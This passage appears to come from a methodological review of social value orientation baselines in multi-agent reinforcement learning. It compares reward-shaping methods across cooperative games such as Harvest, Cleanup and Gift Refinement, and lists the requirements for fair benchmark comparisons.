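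| Coop Mining (6) | 446 | 726 | 648 | 727 at 51.3° |
| Mushrooms (5) | 232 | 398 | 401 | 415 at 63.4° |
| Gift Refinement (5) | 105 | 505 | 228 | 505 at 76.0° |

In the closed and partnership versions of Harvest, the apples are in rooms that agents can defend. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone for a reward of 1 or gold together for 8 each. In Gift Refinement, giving a token to another agent triples it, and tokens can be tripled twice before someone consumes them.

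With the angle penalty at 90°, SVO beat common rewards by 45% in Cleanup, about matched them in Coins and Mushrooms, and did worse in the other five games. The gap was largest in Gift Refinement, where the SVO agents earned less than half as much as agents trained with common rewards.

The table leaves out the ninth game, the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, because its figures appear to be on different scales. SVO at 90° scored 53 and common rewards scored 227, even though the two groups collected similar amounts of the cooperative resource. The SVO figure may be an average per agent and the common-rewards figure a group total, which would explain the gap.

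The agents' behaviour helps explain where the angle penalty fell short. In the open version of Harvest, the SVO agents left an average of 38 apples on the map, compared with 24 under common rewards. Guo and colleagues suggest that altruistic agents leave apples for others, which reduces the total harvest. In Gift Refinement, the SVO agents received 3.8 tokens as gifts, compared with 28.4 under common rewards. The penalty gives them little reason to pass tokens on repeatedly, because an agent with a 90° target incurs no penalty when it earns nothing and the others earn any amount, however small.

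Linear SVO rewards larger totals directly, and it did at least as well as the angle penalty in all eight games. The 18.4° threshold calculated for Unfair Coins does not depend on how common each colour is, so it also applies to Coins. The Coins results fit this calculation, as the agents earned 93 at 14.0°, below the threshold, and 162 at 26.6°, above it.

MAPPO did well in Cleanup and Mushrooms but did worse than common rewards in Gift Refinement and the partnership version of Harvest. Its training was also less stable. In Cleanup, its agents cleaned 134 river tiles, compared with 110 under common rewards and 99 under SVO at 90°. The SVO agents earned more than agents with common rewards while cleaning slightly less. As with reward exchange, this may be because the agents keep some link between their actions and their own reward.

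Returns generally rose with the SVO angle, but less consistently than Guo and colleagues conclude. They describe returns as lowest at 0°, yet in Coop Mining and all three versions of Harvest, returns were slightly higher at 0° than at 22.5°. Harvest returns changed most between 45° and 67.5°, where they at least tripled. In Cleanup, returns rose from 51 to 1,060 over the same interval. These increases are consistent with the theory that a 45° target allows groups to remain equally poor.

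SVO at 0° is also no substitute for selfish training. It earned 12 in Coins and 6 in Mushrooms, compared with 39 and 232 under individual rewards. The angle penalty makes agents at 0° slightly spiteful, so using them as the selfish baseline would exaggerate the benefit of a higher angle.

The study reports no measure of spread for the SVO returns, and the settings listed for Cleanup specify a single seed. It also does not report how returns were divided among the agents, so SVO's high total in Cleanup could hide the same split between cleaners and harvesters that appeared in other experiments.

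These results give some reason to doubt the angle used for the Weighted baseline in the FCGrad study. In Harvest, that baseline counts every other agent's reward half as much as the agent's own. At that ratio, Guo and colleagues' agents earned 283 in the open version of Harvest, compared with 393 at three quarters and 420 when all rewards counted equally. The best ratio may differ with four agents and fixed starting positions, but an angle of about 66°, which gives a ratio of three quarters in a group of four, would have been worth testing. Equal weighting alone would not have matched FCGrad, which also beat collective training.

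### SVO baselines in 2025 and 2026

Other recent studies also use SVO as a baseline, sometimes without calling it that. The table includes objectives equivalent to linear SVO. In every row, all agents in a group have the same orientation.

| Study | Form of SVO | Angle | Added weight | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Angle penalty | 90° | Tuned, 0.5 in Cleanup | Nine games | Above common rewards in Cleanup, level in two games, below in five, one unclear |
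| Guo and colleagues | Reward exchange | 26.6° to 80.5° | None | Same games | Above common rewards or within 5% of them |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Own reward plus linear SVO | Tuned for each game | Tuned for each game | Escape Room, Cleanup, Harvest | Second of three preferences with true rewards in Cleanup, below the optimum in Escape Room, above all methods with estimated rewards in Harvest |
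| *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* | Weighted gradients | 18.4°, 47.9°, 56.3° | None | Unfair Coins, Cleanup, Harvest | Third, second and sixth of seven by Gini coefficient |
| Xu and colleagues | Sum of all returns | 80.5° | None | Cleanup | Below the sum of logarithms |

The ranks depend partly on what researchers call SVO. In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, the agents that earned more than the SVO agents received their own reward plus a multiple of the others' average recent reward. This is also linear SVO, apart from the smoothing over time. The gap between 1,530 and 1,405 therefore reflects the weights chosen for the two versions more than a difference between SVO and another kind of preference.

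Some studies leave out SVO even where it would be informative. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, a method in which agents adjust each other's rewards. An agent that does at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares that reward with its own recent average, and the two agents adjust their training rewards by the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a defector and the cooperator it exploits, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

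DRIVE maintained cooperation when the researchers changed the size of the rewards during training, while methods with fixed incentives often lost it. Linear SVO should also cope with such changes because they do not affect its thresholds (26.6° in this Prisoner's Dilemma). The angle penalty is more sensitive to reward size. One test gradually increased rewards fivefold, which would make a fixed penalty count for only a fifth as much relative to the rewards. An SVO baseline could have shown whether DRIVE's more complex exchange was necessary.

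### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires stating the SVO formula and tuning its settings as carefully as the new method's. This means searching over the angle for linear SVO, and over the angle and weight together for the angle penalty, because a weight chosen at 90° may not suit a lower target angle. The search should use the same score and number of training runs for every method.

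In the DRIVE study, Altmann and colleagues gave the inequity-averse baseline a fixed weight of 5 on being behind and 0.05 on being ahead. These weights rule out mutual cooperation as an equilibrium in the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, where two cooperators get −1 each, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. The penalty for being ahead reduces the exploiter's payoff only to −0.15, so defecting against a cooperator is still better than cooperating. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only if the weight on being ahead is at least 1/3. The experiment therefore cannot show how well a tuned version would have done.

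The comparison should also include mixed populations, since they did best in McKee and colleagues' Cleanup experiment. That experiment did not isolate the effect of mixing, but a comparison should include the best version of a method even when the reason for its success is unclear. Mixed angles would be especially relevant to the FCGrad experiments, where agents start with different advantages. A designer could give agents near the orchard a higher angle than those near the waste, to encourage the agents near the orchard to share the cleaning.

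Methods being compared need equal access to information during training. FCGrad, AgA and SVO all use other agents' rewards, so comparing them is reasonable in this respect. A method that estimates those rewards solves a harder problem. Mohamed and colleagues handle this by testing the same social preferences with both true and estimated rewards. Network sharing and the number of value estimates should also match, because otherwise a difference in returns may come from the networks instead of the objective.

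Researchers should choose the final score before tuning, and it should include only rewards from the environment. Mohamed and colleagues selected settings once by total return and once by Nash welfare, a form of geometric mean. Among all the settings they tried in Cleanup, a method with true rewards had the highest total, and one with estimated rewards had the highest Nash welfare. In the final runs, the agents with the total of 1,530 had a Nash welfare of only 70, while inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards had a lower total but a Nash welfare of 270. If a study reports only one of these scores, the choice between them could therefore reverse the ranking.

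Finally, the comparison needs enough independent training runs, separate from those used to choose the settings. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with Cleanup, the standard deviation at one exchange ratio was 410. At that level, a 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about ±650 with four runs, ±340 with eight and ±190 with 20. SVO at 90° beat common rewards in that game by about 440. Altmann and colleagues used 20 runs for each method, Mohamed and colleagues used eight, and the FCGrad study used four.
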